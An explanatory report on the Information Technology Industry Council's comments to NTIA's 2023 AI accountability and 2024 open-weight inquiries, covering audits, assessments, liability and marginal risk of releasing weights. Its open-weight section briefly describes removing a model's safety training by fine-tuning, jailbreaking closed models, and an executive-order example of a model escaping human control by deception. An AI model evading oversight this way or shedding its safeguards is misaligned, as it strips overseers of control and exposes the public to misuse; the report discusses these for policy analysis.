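# The Information Technology Industry Council's comments to NTIA on AI accountability and open-weight models

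## ITI, NTIA and the two inquiries

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) is a trade association that represents technology companies before governments in the United States and abroad. In 2023 and 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, held two public inquiries into artificial intelligence. The first, on AI accountability, covered how outsiders can know that an AI system is safe and lawful, and what should happen to a company whose system is not. The second covered open-weight models, which anyone can download. ITI filed a comment in the first inquiry. It is unclear whether it also filed one in the second. NTIA closed the inquiries with reports in March and July 2024.

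### ITI and its members

ITI describes its membership by sector. In a letter of 2 February 2024 to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical guidance, ITI (2024) listed hardware, software, digital services, semiconductor, network equipment and other internet companies. Its executive vice president of policy had given a Senate subcommittee nearly the same list in September 2023. In *Written Testimony of Rob Strayer*, Strayer (2023) also included cybersecurity firms and said that members both develop and deploy AI. Neither description names a company, so it is unclear from them which of the well-known AI firms belonged to ITI during the inquiries.

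A developer builds an AI model or system, and a deployer uses it in a particular setting, as a bank does when it screens loan applications with software it has bought. ITI told NIST that developers are best placed to manage risks in the model itself, because they choose the training data and run the tests, and that deployers are best placed to judge the risks of a specific use. Many firms do both, but a rule that shifts a duty from developers to deployers also shifts the cost of meeting it, in ITI's case possibly from one member to another.

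Open release divides the industry along a different line. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Some companies keep the weights private and let customers use the model only through a website or a programming interface. Others publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight whether or not they also release the code and training data. Anyone with suitable code can then run the model on their own machines and retrain it for other purposes. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) explains that the company cannot withdraw the model, because people who have downloaded the weights can pass them on.

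Limits on open release could help a firm that sells access to a closed model, because free models of similar quality compete with it. The same limits would undermine the plans of a firm that gives weights away to attract developers to its other products. A chipmaker might sell to both kinds of firm and care mostly that neither business shrinks. These are inferences from how the businesses work; ITI did not describe its members' interests in these terms.

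The companies also don't divide neatly into open and closed camps, because one company can want to release its smaller models openly and keep its best ones closed. Axios' *NTIA calls for high risk AI audits* (2024) associated Microsoft and OpenAI with closed systems, and Meta and Google with more open ones. But in its July report, NTIA listed Microsoft, Google and Meta among the developers that had released downloadable models, while noting that these were not always their most advanced.

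An association with members on several sides has a reason to argue about procedure and avoid choosing between open and closed models. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) did roughly that when it asked regulators to favour neither approach and to regulate according to risk. But CCIA is a separate body, and its statement is not evidence of what ITI thought.

### What NTIA can do with a comment

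NTIA is the president's principal adviser on telecommunications and information policy. It does not regulate AI companies and cannot order an audit, license a model or fine a developer. It produced a report from each of these inquiries.

Both inquiries began with a request for comment, in which an agency publishes questions and invites anyone to answer in writing. An agency writing a binding regulation must respond to significant comments, or a court may strike the regulation down. NTIA was not writing a regulation in either case, so it did not have to respond to the comments.

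A commenter who persuades NTIA therefore gets a recommendation that others act. In the March 2024 report, NTIA addressed its eight recommendations to federal agencies or to the federal government as a whole. It repeatedly told agencies to use "existing and/or new authorities", but it could not grant new authorities itself.

### The 2023 inquiry on accountability

NTIA published its request on 13 April 2023 (docket NTIA-2023-0005), with comments due by 12 June. In its Federal Register notice (2023), the agency asked about voluntary and regulatory measures that would give outsiders reliable evidence that AI systems are "legal, effective, ethical, safe, and otherwise trustworthy". The 34 questions covered evaluating systems before and after they go into use, the conditions for certifying them, models of oversight from other industries, and whether government should require audits or licences.

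Four days after the deadline, NTIA (2023) announced that it had received roughly 1,447 comments. According to NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), published in March, about 1,250 came from individuals writing for themselves and about 175 from organisations or people writing in an institutional capacity. Industry, including trade associations, supplied about 48% of the institutional group, advocacy nonprofits about 37%, and academic and other research organisations about 15%. An NTIA employee read every comment.

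By those figures, industry sent roughly 84 filings, including ITI's, which made up nearly half of the institutional comments but only about 6% of the total. The number of filings is a poor measure of how many organisations took part, since one filing can represent several. *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration* (Chilson and Rinehart, 2023), for example, came from a research centre at Utah State University and had several think tanks as cosigners. A trade association files on behalf of its members, who can also file their own comments.

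NTIA defines AI accountability more narrowly than the everyday word. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), the full printed version of the March report, describes a chain in which information about a system (documentation, disclosures, access for researchers) is used in evaluations, and evaluations lead to consequences such as liability, regulation or the loss of customers. A company that publishes its model's limitations has provided information, but it has not been held to account until a regulator, a court or a buyer acts on that information.

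Two kinds of evaluation come up constantly in the arguments over this chain. An impact assessment is a structured review, usually by the company itself, of the harm a system could do and how the company reduces that harm. An independent audit is an evaluation against stated criteria by someone other than the company that built or uses the system. NTIA eventually recommended that government require independent evaluation for some high-risk systems, meaning those whose use could seriously harm people's safety or rights. Who decides which systems are high-risk, and by what criteria, was disputed throughout.

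The March report is nearly silent on copyright, which other agencies were studying, and it leaves open-weight models to the second inquiry.

### The 2024 inquiry on open weights

The second inquiry originated in Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.6 required the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of NTIA and consulting the Secretary of State, to gather public views on the risks and benefits of "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. The Secretary of Commerce then had to submit a report to the president with policy recommendations.

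The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, generally without hand-labelled examples, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and applies across a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform very well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control by deception. A model that fits this description meets the definition even if it has safeguards. Many downloadable models are too small or too weak to meet it, so "open-weight model" is the wider term.

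NTIA (2024) announced the request for comment on 21 February 2024 and published it in the Federal Register on 26 February under docket NTIA-2023-0009. The public had 30 days to comment, until 27 March, compared with 60 days in the accountability inquiry.

In a letter of 14 March, four trade associations asked NTIA's administrator, Alan Davidson, for at least 60 more days to comment. They argued that the questions were too broad to answer well in the time allowed, beginning with how to define "open" and "widely available". The letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Multi-Association NTIA Comment Extension Request* (2024), was also signed by the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), CCIA and the Enterprise Cloud Coalition. ITI did not sign, but this is weak evidence of its views, since it may have found 30 days enough, asked for more time separately or never seen the letter.

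NTIA kept its original comment deadline. In the Chamber's 27 March filing, Richards (2024) still complained about the short comment period. NTIA published its accountability report the same day, so people commenting on open weights had no real chance to take it into account, although Davidson told reporters that the two subjects were related. On 5 April, NTIA (2024) reported a total of 332 comments, less than a quarter of the number in the first inquiry. The agency also held two public events before it reported in July.

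Much of that report's reasoning depends on marginal risk, which is the risk that releasing a model's weights adds to what closed models and other existing technology already make possible. If a search engine already gives an attacker the same help as an open model, the model's marginal risk is small, even if the attack would be terrible. NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but it did not rule out future restrictions.

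### The record of ITI's filings

In its letter to NIST, ITI referred staff to its 2023 comment on AI accountability and linked to a copy. The filing could not be opened, so its exact date, signatory and length are not established, and the main evidence of what ITI argued is its own summary in the NIST letter. An index in the docket, document NTIA-2023-0005-1452, matches commenters' names to their comment numbers.

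In its short summary, ITI wrote that the submission gave its "initial perspectives" on evaluating and auditing AI systems, including the role of impact assessments. The next sentence, that evaluation and auditing should depend on risk and context, seems to continue the summary. ITI then writes about what "we believe", and may be giving NIST its view as of February 2024, eight months after the comment deadline and with an executive order issued in between.

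Besides Strayer's Senate testimony, ITI's statements from the period include *Written Testimony of Courtney Lang* (Lang, 2023). Lang, the vice president who ran ITI's global AI policy work, gave it to a House subcommittee that November. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, has described ITI's AI Accountability Framework, which divides responsibilities between developers and deployers. These sources are good evidence of ITI's public position but weaker evidence of what it told NTIA.

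There is less evidence about ITI's role in the 2024 inquiry. In its July report's notes on degrees of openness and on marginal risk, NTIA quotes SIIA, CCIA, the Chamber, the software group BSA and the Consumer Technology Association, but not ITI. This is at most weak evidence that ITI did not comment, because NTIA received 332 comments and quoted only some of them. It is unclear whether ITI filed its own comment, joined someone else's or stayed out.

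### Citation, agreement and influence

NTIA could cite a comment, agree with it, reject it or pass over it, but each of these is less informative than it looks.

A citation shows that someone on the staff found a passage useful, sometimes as an example of the opposing view. In the July report, NTIA quotes the Center for AI Policy's estimate that open models trail closed ones by about a year and a half. In the same note, NTIA uses "But see", the legal signal for a contrary authority, to cite Meta, which had denied that anyone could make such an estimate in general.

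An agency's silence is even harder to interpret. Many people wrote to NTIA about copyright in 2023, but the report barely covered it because the agency had put the subject out of scope, not because it had weighed their arguments and rejected them. The signatories' request for a later deadline is a clearer case of rejection, since NTIA did not grant it.

Agreement between ITI's comments and NTIA's recommendations is the evidence of influence most likely to mislead. NTIA's *Requisites for AI Accountability* (2024), a chapter of the March report, collects views that a large share of commenters held, and NTIA notes that most of these fit its recommendations. When dozens of others made the same point as ITI, a matching recommendation cannot show that ITI's comment made the difference. Marginal risk is an extreme case because Meta, Microsoft, the Chamber, Mozilla and the advocacy group Center for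 Democracy & Technology all pressed the idea on NTIA.

NTIA sometimes held a view before anyone submitted comments. Its April 2023 request already discussed impact assessments and audits, and drew on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to handling AI risks. If ITI then urged NTIA to build on the framework and NTIA did so, the comment may have changed nothing. But Strayer told the Senate that ITI and its members had been active in developing the framework, so ITI could have had some influence on NTIA's thinking that the docket does not record. NTIA also met many interested parties in person, and those conversations would not appear in footnotes.

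The evidence of influence would be stronger if a report cited ITI for a proposal that appeared in neither NTIA's questions nor anyone else's comments.

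## Assessments, audits and liability in the 2023 inquiry

In NTIA's March 2024 report, Goodman cites ITI in four notes. One refers to ITI's comment in the inquiry. The other three refer to a guide that ITI published in August 2023, two months after the comment deadline. The guide covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build products on. Together with ITI's congressional testimony and its letter to NIST, the notes give a fairly clear picture of ITI's views on company assessments and on the division of duties between developers and deployers. These sources show less about its view of outside audits and very little about its view of liability.

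### The case for company assessments

In the one note on ITI's comment, Goodman cites pages 4 and 5 and groups ITI with TechNet, BSA, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the software company Workday as commenters who discussed how ready internal assessments were and how immature the standards for external ones were. NTIA accepted the point, writing that internal evaluations were currently "more mature and robust" than independent ones, which made them appropriate for many companies. But it added that self-assessments were unlikely to be sufficient.

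NTIA values a company's own assessment because the company has material that an outsider would have to ask for, such as training data and test results, and because it can measure its practices against an established protocol. Many commenters suggested using NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which ITI had helped to develop. NTIA warns that the benefit depends on whether management sees the findings and cares about them.

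Companies that assess their own AI systems have a motive to go easy on themselves. The engineering association IEEE told NTIA that letting developers certify their own software was "a clear conflict of interest". Companies also often keep their assessments private, and forcing them to publish might not help. BSA warned that staff may look less hard for problems if they know outsiders will read the assessment. NTIA took that risk seriously. But the public cannot check an assessment that is candid only while it stays private, which is a reason to have someone outside the company evaluate the system too.

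The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, wanted binding rules. In its filing, EPIC (2023) pointed NTIA to safeguards that it and others had already recommended, including the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. In August 2023 it published a governance framework with two other groups, Accountable Tech and AI Now. Goodman quotes the framework's central demand, that "companies should have to prove their AI offerings are not harmful". The three groups distrusted regimes that rely mainly on auditing, especially when a company audits itself or hires a contractor to do it. They thought such regimes strengthen the largest firms and make it harder for regulators to enforce the law. EPIC's support for mandatory rules is therefore hard to cite in favor of making audits the main one.

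Data & Society, a research institute, also asked for a mandatory accountability framework. It told NTIA that without binding requirements, documentation practices "remain voluntary, scattered, and wholly unsynchronized".

A group can prefer internal assessments without wanting the law to require them. BSA opposed mandatory third-party audits but, according to Goodman, wanted government to require developers and deployers of high-risk systems to conduct impact assessments. Companies would do these assessments themselves. It is unclear whether ITI would have accepted such a requirement.

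### Were outside audits premature?

Other trade associations objected to mandatory audits. TechNet (2023), which represents technology executives, called them premature and said that many companies already ran internal audits and impact assessments. BSA's *Comments on the National Information and Telecommunications Administration AI Accountability Policy* described the audit ecosystem as too immature to support mandatory audits. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) reported "strong apprehensions" about any audit requirement and wanted more research, standardisation and trained practitioners first.

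ITI may have agreed with the argument against an audit mandate, but the wording is not its own. NTIA's note shows that ITI discussed the immaturity of external standards, which is only a premise of that argument. In February 2024, ITI told NIST that evaluation and auditing should depend on risk and context, a view consistent with requiring audits for a few dangerous systems or for none.

NTIA doesn't name ITI among the commenters who argued against audit requirements or those who thought voluntary commitments would suffice. This is weak evidence that ITI's position was softer than theirs, because NTIA also leaves ITI out of its list of twenty commenters who wanted accountability measures to match the level of risk, a view ITI had stated by February 2024.

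The argument from immaturity rests on the lack of agreed standards for auditing AI. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with accepted accounting rules. In 2023, an auditor checking whether a hiring system was fair had no equivalent rules. The auditor would have had to choose the measure of fairness, the test data and the pass mark, so two competent auditors could have reached opposite verdicts on the same system. A company could also have hired an undemanding auditor and advertised the result, a practice Goodman had called "audit-washing" in earlier academic work.

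The research group GovAI told NTIA that few people and organisations had the expertise to audit the most advanced models. The Chamber put the cost of an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars, which could seriously burden a small firm. The Certification Working Group, another commenter, replied that audits cost little compared with developing a system.

NTIA largely agreed. In the section on standards, Goodman describes the lack of agreed technical standards as a barrier to evaluation, perhaps especially for foundation models, and cites in support ITI's August 2023 guide, which had recommended investing in metrics for bias and foundation model performance. NTIA added that the main international standards bodies usually take about three years to produce a standard, and that buying the standards commenters had mentioned would cost more than $1,700.

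Standards bodies can define how to measure the difference in a system's error rates between two groups of people, but they are poorly placed to decide how large a difference society should tolerate. NTIA concluded that separate legal requirements would have to set such norms. Government therefore need not wait for technical standards, which might never settle the matter.

Some audits also need much less agreement than others. If a vendor advertises that its system detects 95% of fraudulent payments, an auditor can test that claim without a general theory of trustworthy AI. Goodman notes that such evaluations suit yes-or-no findings, and that consumer protection law already provides remedies for false claims. The argument from immaturity is much stronger against broad audits of fairness or safety than against checks of a company's claims about its own product.

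Few companies buy a demanding audit unless a law or a customer requires one, and few people train as auditors if there are no buyers. NTIA expected audit requirements to speed up the profession's growth, but accepted that the requirements might need a delayed start. In Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024), NTIA administrator Alan Davidson said that a well-functioning audit system could take years to build and would need a workforce of independent AI auditors.

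The history of financial auditing gives NTIA's position some support. The accounting firm PwC told the agency that the 1929 stock market crash led to the first requirements for public companies to report and undergo audits, and that the collapse of Enron and other companies led to more. But AI auditors in 2023 had nothing like the long bookkeeping tradition that accountants could draw on in 1929. The immaturity of AI audits was a good reason not to require them for every high-risk system at once, but a weaker reason to reject a narrow requirement that took effect later.

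### Developers and deployers

ITI's August 2023 guide divides duties between developers and deployers much as its letter to NIST did six months later. In the passage Goodman quotes, ITI says deployers are best positioned to assess the risks of a specific use "when equipped with necessary information from developers".

The condition about information matters because an employer that buys a hiring system can't judge whether it suits the local applicants without knowing whose data the developer trained it on. NTIA cites ITI's guide here, noting that the information gap may be especially large for foundation models. NTIA also wanted deployers to tell developers how they had modified a system and what happened when they used it. It pointed out that a deployer who retrains a model becomes partly a developer.

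ITI's guide also recommended that organisations tell consumers when they are interacting with an AI system. NTIA cites this as support for disclosure by chatbots and similar tools.

Dividing duties by role lets each company shift responsibility to the other. Salesforce, which sells AI tools to businesses, told NTIA that the customer decides how to use a general-purpose tool and knows the risk to the people affected. The customer may answer that it never saw how the tool worked. Firmly requiring developers to hand over test results would reduce this problem, but ITI's wording sets no minimum and describes developers as assessing their models "to the best of their ability".

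### Existing law, sectors and liability

In her November 2023 testimony to the House subcommittee, Lang asked policymakers to look first to existing law, tailor any new rules to particular sectors, and avoid classifying an entire sector as high-risk. Much existing law applies regardless of the tools a company uses. An employer that discriminates unlawfully is not excused just because software ranked the candidates, and a second law on the same conduct might add cost without adding protection.

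Four federal enforcement agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had similarly written in a joint statement, which Goodman quotes, that existing legal authorities apply to automated systems as they do to other practices. The FTC had used its authority this way as early as 2015, when it accused the sellers of a phone app of falsely claiming that its algorithms could detect melanoma from photographs of moles.

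Even when a law applies, it can be of little use to the person harmed. The Center for Democracy & Technology told NTIA that victims of discrimination may not know that a company used AI, let alone how the system worked or what data went into it, so they may lack the evidence to start a case. Attorneys general from 23 states and territories argued that required disclosure about high-risk systems would help people decide which are fair. Relying on existing law therefore works much better if companies also have to disclose information. It is unclear how much compulsory disclosure ITI would have accepted.

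NTIA doesn't cite ITI in its section on liability, and what ITI's 2023 comment said on the subject is not established. Lang's testimony is the closest evidence, but support for looking first to existing law doesn't show who ITI thinks should pay when something goes wrong. NTIA also left that question open. Goodman describes how AI liability works as largely beyond the report's scope and lists unresolved issues, such as whether a victim should have to prove fault and whether auditors should be liable for faulty audits. Commenters disagreed. The AI company Anthropic warned that making developers solely responsible for all harm could hinder progress, while Senator Dick Durbin opposed any exemption from liability for those who develop, deploy or use AI.

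The two positions on sectors are close but not identical. According to Axios, Davidson told reporters that high risk would look different from one sector to another, and NTIA wanted risk assessments to consider how and where a company uses a system. Lang objected to labelling whole sectors for a similar reason. A bank may use AI both to approve loans and to sort its post, and only the loan system deserves much scrutiny. Yet NTIA used the kind of label Lang opposed when, in explaining its sixth recommendation, it suggested considering checks before release for "AI systems in high-risk sectors" and gave health care and finance as examples.

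### What NTIA recommended

Three of NTIA's eight recommendations directly concern this dispute. In Recommendation 1, NTIA asks federal agencies to work with interested parties on guidelines for audits and auditors, including audit methods and auditor certification. This responds to the field's immaturity, which ITI and others had described. In Recommendation 3, NTIA asks agencies to help work out how existing liability rules apply to AI and to supplement them "as needed". NTIA proposed to begin by convening legal experts and affected communities, which is compatible with Lang's preference for existing law.

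ITI and NTIA could have disagreed over Recommendation 6, in which NTIA asks agencies to "require as needed independent evaluations and regulatory inspections" of high-risk models and systems. Goodman explains that such systems should "in some circumstances" face mandatory independent evaluation or certification, in some cases both before and after release. Earlier in the report, NTIA more directly calls audits "probably appropriate for any high-risk application or model" and says it will recommend requiring them for designated high-risk systems wherever regulators have the authority. In the final chapter, it concedes that requiring audits of all high-risk systems may not yet be feasible.

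These qualifiers let an agency that sees no need for an audit require none and still claim to follow the recommendation. The wording is consistent with ITI's principle that auditing should depend on risk and context. But NTIA also wrote that federal policy should not "lean entirely on purely voluntary best practices" and that government should require some measures according to risk. The surviving evidence doesn't show whether ITI thought outside audits should always be voluntary, which would contradict NTIA's view, or wanted to wait for better standards, which would be a disagreement mainly about timing.

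### A patient harmed by a diagnostic model

Suppose a hospital buys a model that looks for tumours in chest scans. The vendor trained it on images from modern scanners, and it misses more tumours in scans from the hospital's older machines. A radiologist relies on a result that shows no tumour, and a patient's cancer goes untreated for a year.

Under ITI's division of duties, the vendor assesses the model and documents its limits, and the hospital assesses whether the model suits its patients, equipment and staff. NTIA would expect the same and would also want the hospital to report the missed tumour to the vendor. The hospital's assessment was at fault if the vendor had warned about older scanners, but the vendor was at fault if it knew about the problem and didn't disclose it. Fault is harder to assign if nobody tested the model on older scanners, because each side can argue that the other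 should have done so.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already regulates some AI systems as medical devices, which it sorts into three classes. According to Goodman, most Class I devices are exempt from review before sale, most Class II devices require a notification to the FDA, and most Class III devices require its approval. ITI's preference for sector rules would leave the diagnostic model with the FDA, and there is no evidence that ITI also wanted an outside audit. Under Recommendation 6, the FDA could also require an independent evaluation, but only if it saw the need. Even then, an auditor would have caught the problem only by testing the model on images from older scanners, because a review of the vendor's paperwork could easily have missed it.

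Neither ITI nor NTIA says who should compensate the patient. Under existing law, the patient might sue the radiologist or hospital for negligence, or the vendor over a defective product, and the outcome would depend on the facts and state law. NTIA would start from that law and study whether it needs additions.

The two approaches differ more in the evidence the patient could obtain. NTIA proposed standard disclosures, a national registry of audits that companies can make public, and a database of harmful incidents. Any of these might reveal that the model had failed elsewhere. Without them, the patient would depend more on records that the vendor and the hospital chose to keep, and might never learn that a model had read the scan.

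### ITI's framework and the end of the executive order

In July 2024, four months after NTIA's report, ITI published an AI Accountability Framework with seven baseline practices. According to MeriTalk, ITI wanted to show what companies were already doing to develop and deploy AI responsibly, and to inform policy. The framework covers high-risk uses and frontier models, the most capable ones available. It also introduces "auditability", meaning that an organisation keeps records of its risk assessments.

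Auditability is a much weaker commitment than an audit. NTIA uses "audit" only for independent evaluations, while a company could be auditable in ITI's sense for years without an outsider examining its systems. The records still matter, because an auditor, or the lawyer for the patient in the example above, can't easily reconstruct tests that nobody wrote down. But a trade association's framework doesn't require anyone to keep or share those records, so Data & Society's complaint about voluntary documentation applies to it too.

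President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. NTIA had opened its accountability inquiry six months before President Biden signed that order, so the revocation did not formally cancel the report, but it removed much of the report's practical support. Goodman had called the recommendations "a natural follow-on" to the order. Recommendation 1 relied on NIST's work under the order, and a separate recommendation on research referred to the new U.S. AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

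Recommendation 6 had never required audits, so there was no requirement to repeal. Agencies such as the FDA kept the powers Congress had given them. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced the Biden administration's guidance on the government's own use of AI but still told agencies to test high-impact systems and assess their effects before using them. It is unclear whether ITI changed its position on audits or liability in 2025 or 2026.

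## Open release of model weights in the 2024 inquiry

The 2023 argument about assessments and audits assumed that a company could correct a system after someone found a fault in it. A developer that has published a model's weights has partly lost that ability. It can publish a better version, but the faulty one stays in circulation.

### Why open weights are a separate problem

NTIA cites Mixtral 8x7b as an example of a release that nobody can withdraw. The French company Mistral AI distributed the model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. The software platform GitHub pointed out to NTIA that most things posted online stay obscure, so a model's spread depends heavily on the sites that promote it. This is reassuring for minor models, but much less so for a model that attackers are looking for.

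People who have the weights can also remove a model's safeguards. Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters around them. Anyone running the model on their own machine can leave out the filters and fine-tune the model (train it a little further) until it stops refusing. NTIA cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, without much loss of performance.

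Even if a developer leaves dangerous abilities out of a model, others may be able to add them later. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA about Evo, a model for designing DNA and proteins. Within a month of its release, someone had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of a group of viruses that infect humans. Those viruses are not known to cause disease, but the same method could work with viruses that do.

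Closed models have weaknesses too. Users write prompts that get forbidden answers from them, which is called jailbreaking, and some companies let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights. But the company can watch for abuse, block accounts and fix a flaw for all users at once. OpenAI told NTIA that it and Microsoft had disrupted state-linked hackers who were using its models, which would have been impossible if the hackers had run the models on their own hardware. NTIA noted that the hackers had used closed models even though open ones existed.

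The same loss of control also has benefits. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to another company, and a researcher can study it without the developer's permission. NTIA considered access to weights necessary for most useful testing of foundation models, but not sufficient for thorough testing. Open release therefore helps with the independent audits discussed in the first inquiry, but their findings become harder to act on.

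### ITI's 2024 comment

ITI commented in the 2024 inquiry, though NTIA does not cite it in any of the 286 notes to its July report. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, included ITI in its round-up, *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*. According to the round-up, ITI recommended a risk-based approach because the degree of risk varies among open foundation models. It also called risk management a shared responsibility across the AI value chain, the series of organisations that build, adapt and use a model.

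No account of the comment found so far shows how ITI defined openness, which benefits and risks it named, whether it used the concept of marginal risk, or whether it opposed restrictions. Among other associations, SIIA (2024), which had about 375 members, told NTIA to view openness as a gradient, with weights as one of several components a developer can share. BSA asked the agency to avoid restricting open models.

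A risk-based approach rules out treating every open model alike. It doesn't specify how to handle the most dangerous ones, so people who want to ban their release could endorse it as readily as people who oppose any ban.

The idea of shared responsibility is more substantive because it continues ITI's earlier division of duties between developers and deployers. It works well for accidents. If a power company installs an open model with a security flaw, both the developer and the company want the flaw fixed. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect such companies, told NTIA that developers and deployers could reduce this kind of harm by building in protections from the start.

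Deliberate misuse is different because the deployer is the attacker. The developer can't intervene after release, so it must do its part to prevent misuse beforehand. After release, prevention depends on people who may have no connection with the model, such as laboratory suppliers and email providers. The software company Databricks wanted to put most obligations on deployers, which would leave even less protection against malicious deployers. ITI's wording at least keeps the developer involved, although the summary doesn't say what the developer must do.

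### Computing power and disclosure

ITI was more specific in its November 2023 testimony to the House subcommittee, where Lang doubted that the computing power used to train a model indicates how risky it is and questioned the disclosure duties placed on developers. She testified four months before the comment deadline on open weights, so her testimony is evidence of ITI's general position, not of what it told NTIA.

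The executive order of October 2023 had made both points urgent by requiring developers of the most powerful models to report safety-test results to the government. Until officials set a better threshold, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

NTIA largely shared Lang's doubt. It called such measures rough estimates, useful as a "first step" in finding models that deserve scrutiny. It also listed other factors, including the quality of the training data and performance on particular tasks. Its main example was Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and beats the older Llama 2 70B, which has 70 billion, on several benchmarks.

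That example is better evidence against counting parameters than against measuring computation. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the pieces of text a model learns from. Meta trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens and the larger one on about 2 trillion:

- Llama 3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 operations
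- Llama 2 70B: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) ≈ 8.4 × 10^23 operations

One model is nearly nine times the size of the other, but they took similar amounts of computation. The newer model did better with slightly less computation, so computation is an imperfect guide to ability, though in this case it is far less misleading than size.

Specialised models are better evidence for Lang's view. NTIA noted that some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of parameters, and that a personal computer is enough to make a deepfake video. A general threshold would miss both. Still, developers can estimate computation before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. Computation is therefore a reasonable trigger for closer testing, even if it is a poor basis for banning a model.

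Cheaper training complicates any threshold. Regulators have a reason to lower the threshold if small models become dangerous, but NTIA observed that if very many people can train such models, a rule covering all of them may become impossible to enforce, which is a reason to cover fewer.

NTIA and Lang disagreed more about disclosure. NTIA wanted the government to encourage audits and disclosures and, "if appropriate", compel them, including for closed models. It conceded that the duties could be costly, especially for small companies, and could expose trade secrets. But the government can't monitor models it knows nothing about, and developers hold some of the best evidence. Anyone who objects to particular duties therefore needs to propose another way of getting the information.

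### Should the riskiest weights stay closed?

In its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, mainly called for better methods of forecasting when highly capable AI might arrive and for government to prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. Castro (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, opposed restrictions, arguing that they would slow innovation and weaken American competitiveness without reducing risk.

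The irreversibility of release supports the Center for AI Policy's proposal. A government that wrongly holds back a safe model can allow its release a year later, but it cannot undo the release of a dangerous one. The delay still hurts the researchers and small firms that would have used the model. The proposal also depends on someone identifying high-risk models before release, and the tests for doing so were immature in 2024.

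Castro's claim that restrictions would be ineffective is much stronger for models with close foreign competitors than for the most advanced model in the world. NTIA accepted that if other countries capable of building such models allow their release, the risks will persist whatever the United States does. But if an American company has a dangerous model that nobody else can match, keeping its weights private could allow time to prepare defences.

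The Center for Data Innovation also drew on earlier debates about encryption, according to the Open Source Initiative. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption, but programmers elsewhere could write their own from published mathematics. An advanced AI model is harder to recreate. NTIA put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at around $100 million. Copying a published model costs almost nothing, so a ban imposed after release would probably fail, as the encryption controls did, but one imposed before release might work.

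The First Amendment could also limit restrictions on releasing model weights. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) and other commenters raised it, and some courts have applied it to computer source code. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has argued that it gives no general right to distribute weights. NTIA did not settle the matter, but it expected a restriction based on what a model can do, such as evade human control, to face fewer legal problems than one based on expression.

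ITI's known position is compatible with either Castro's or the Center for AI Policy's. It would conflict with Castro's if ITI accepted restrictions on the riskiest models, and with the Center's if ITI thought safeguards elsewhere in the value chain were always enough.

### How NTIA measured marginal risk

To assess marginal risk, NTIA compared open models with closed ones and with existing technology. The risk also had to be greater than that from AI models too small to meet the executive order's definition, and it had to come from future releases and add to the risk from models people can already download. NTIA applied this last condition mainly to proposals for restricting weights.

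The report's clearest examples of marginal risk from open models are sexual images of children and intimate images of adults made without their consent. NTIA found that open models had made such images much easier to produce. Before generative AI, a realistic fake took considerable skill and time. Companies with closed models can block requests for these images, although the fake images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 came from a closed model. NTIA concluded that open models increased the marginal risk over both closed models and existing technology, partly because the volume of images could overwhelm police and platforms.

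But the case doesn't meet all of NTIA's conditions for restricting large models. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image model that people have used for this purpose, has 860 million parameters, far below the tens of billions in the executive order's definition. A ban on releasing larger models would not affect it, and it is already on many computers. NTIA itself cited these images as an example of a harm that a badly aimed restriction would miss. Action against websites and apps that make or spread the images would probably do more.

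The method can miss risk that builds up over successive releases. Each new open model becomes part of the baseline for judging the next, so ten models could each add a small risk and together add a large one. NTIA warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another, but gave no rule for adding up small increases in risk.

### Why NTIA did not restrict open weights

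NTIA considered restricting weights, monitoring the risks, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring, along with some support for open models, and recommended that government not restrict the weights of dual-use foundation models "at this time". A ban would have made it harder to gather the evidence NTIA lacked, because outside researchers learn much of what they know about AI from models they can download.

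NTIA acknowledged that if it waited for evidence to justify a restriction, that evidence might appear only after a dangerous model was public. It therefore treated closed models as an early warning. If a closed model could help with a cyberattack, open models would probably be able to do the same within months or years. NTIA called this interval the "policymaking runway".

Estimates of how far open models lagged behind closed ones varied. NTIA quoted the Center for AI Policy's figure of about a year and a half and the company Unlearn.AI's estimate that open models were six months to a year behind OpenAI's closed models. Stability AI, which releases open models, thought the gap had shrunk from about 28 months to between eight and ten. Eight months is a short time for an agency to test a model, agree on a response and find the legal authority to act.

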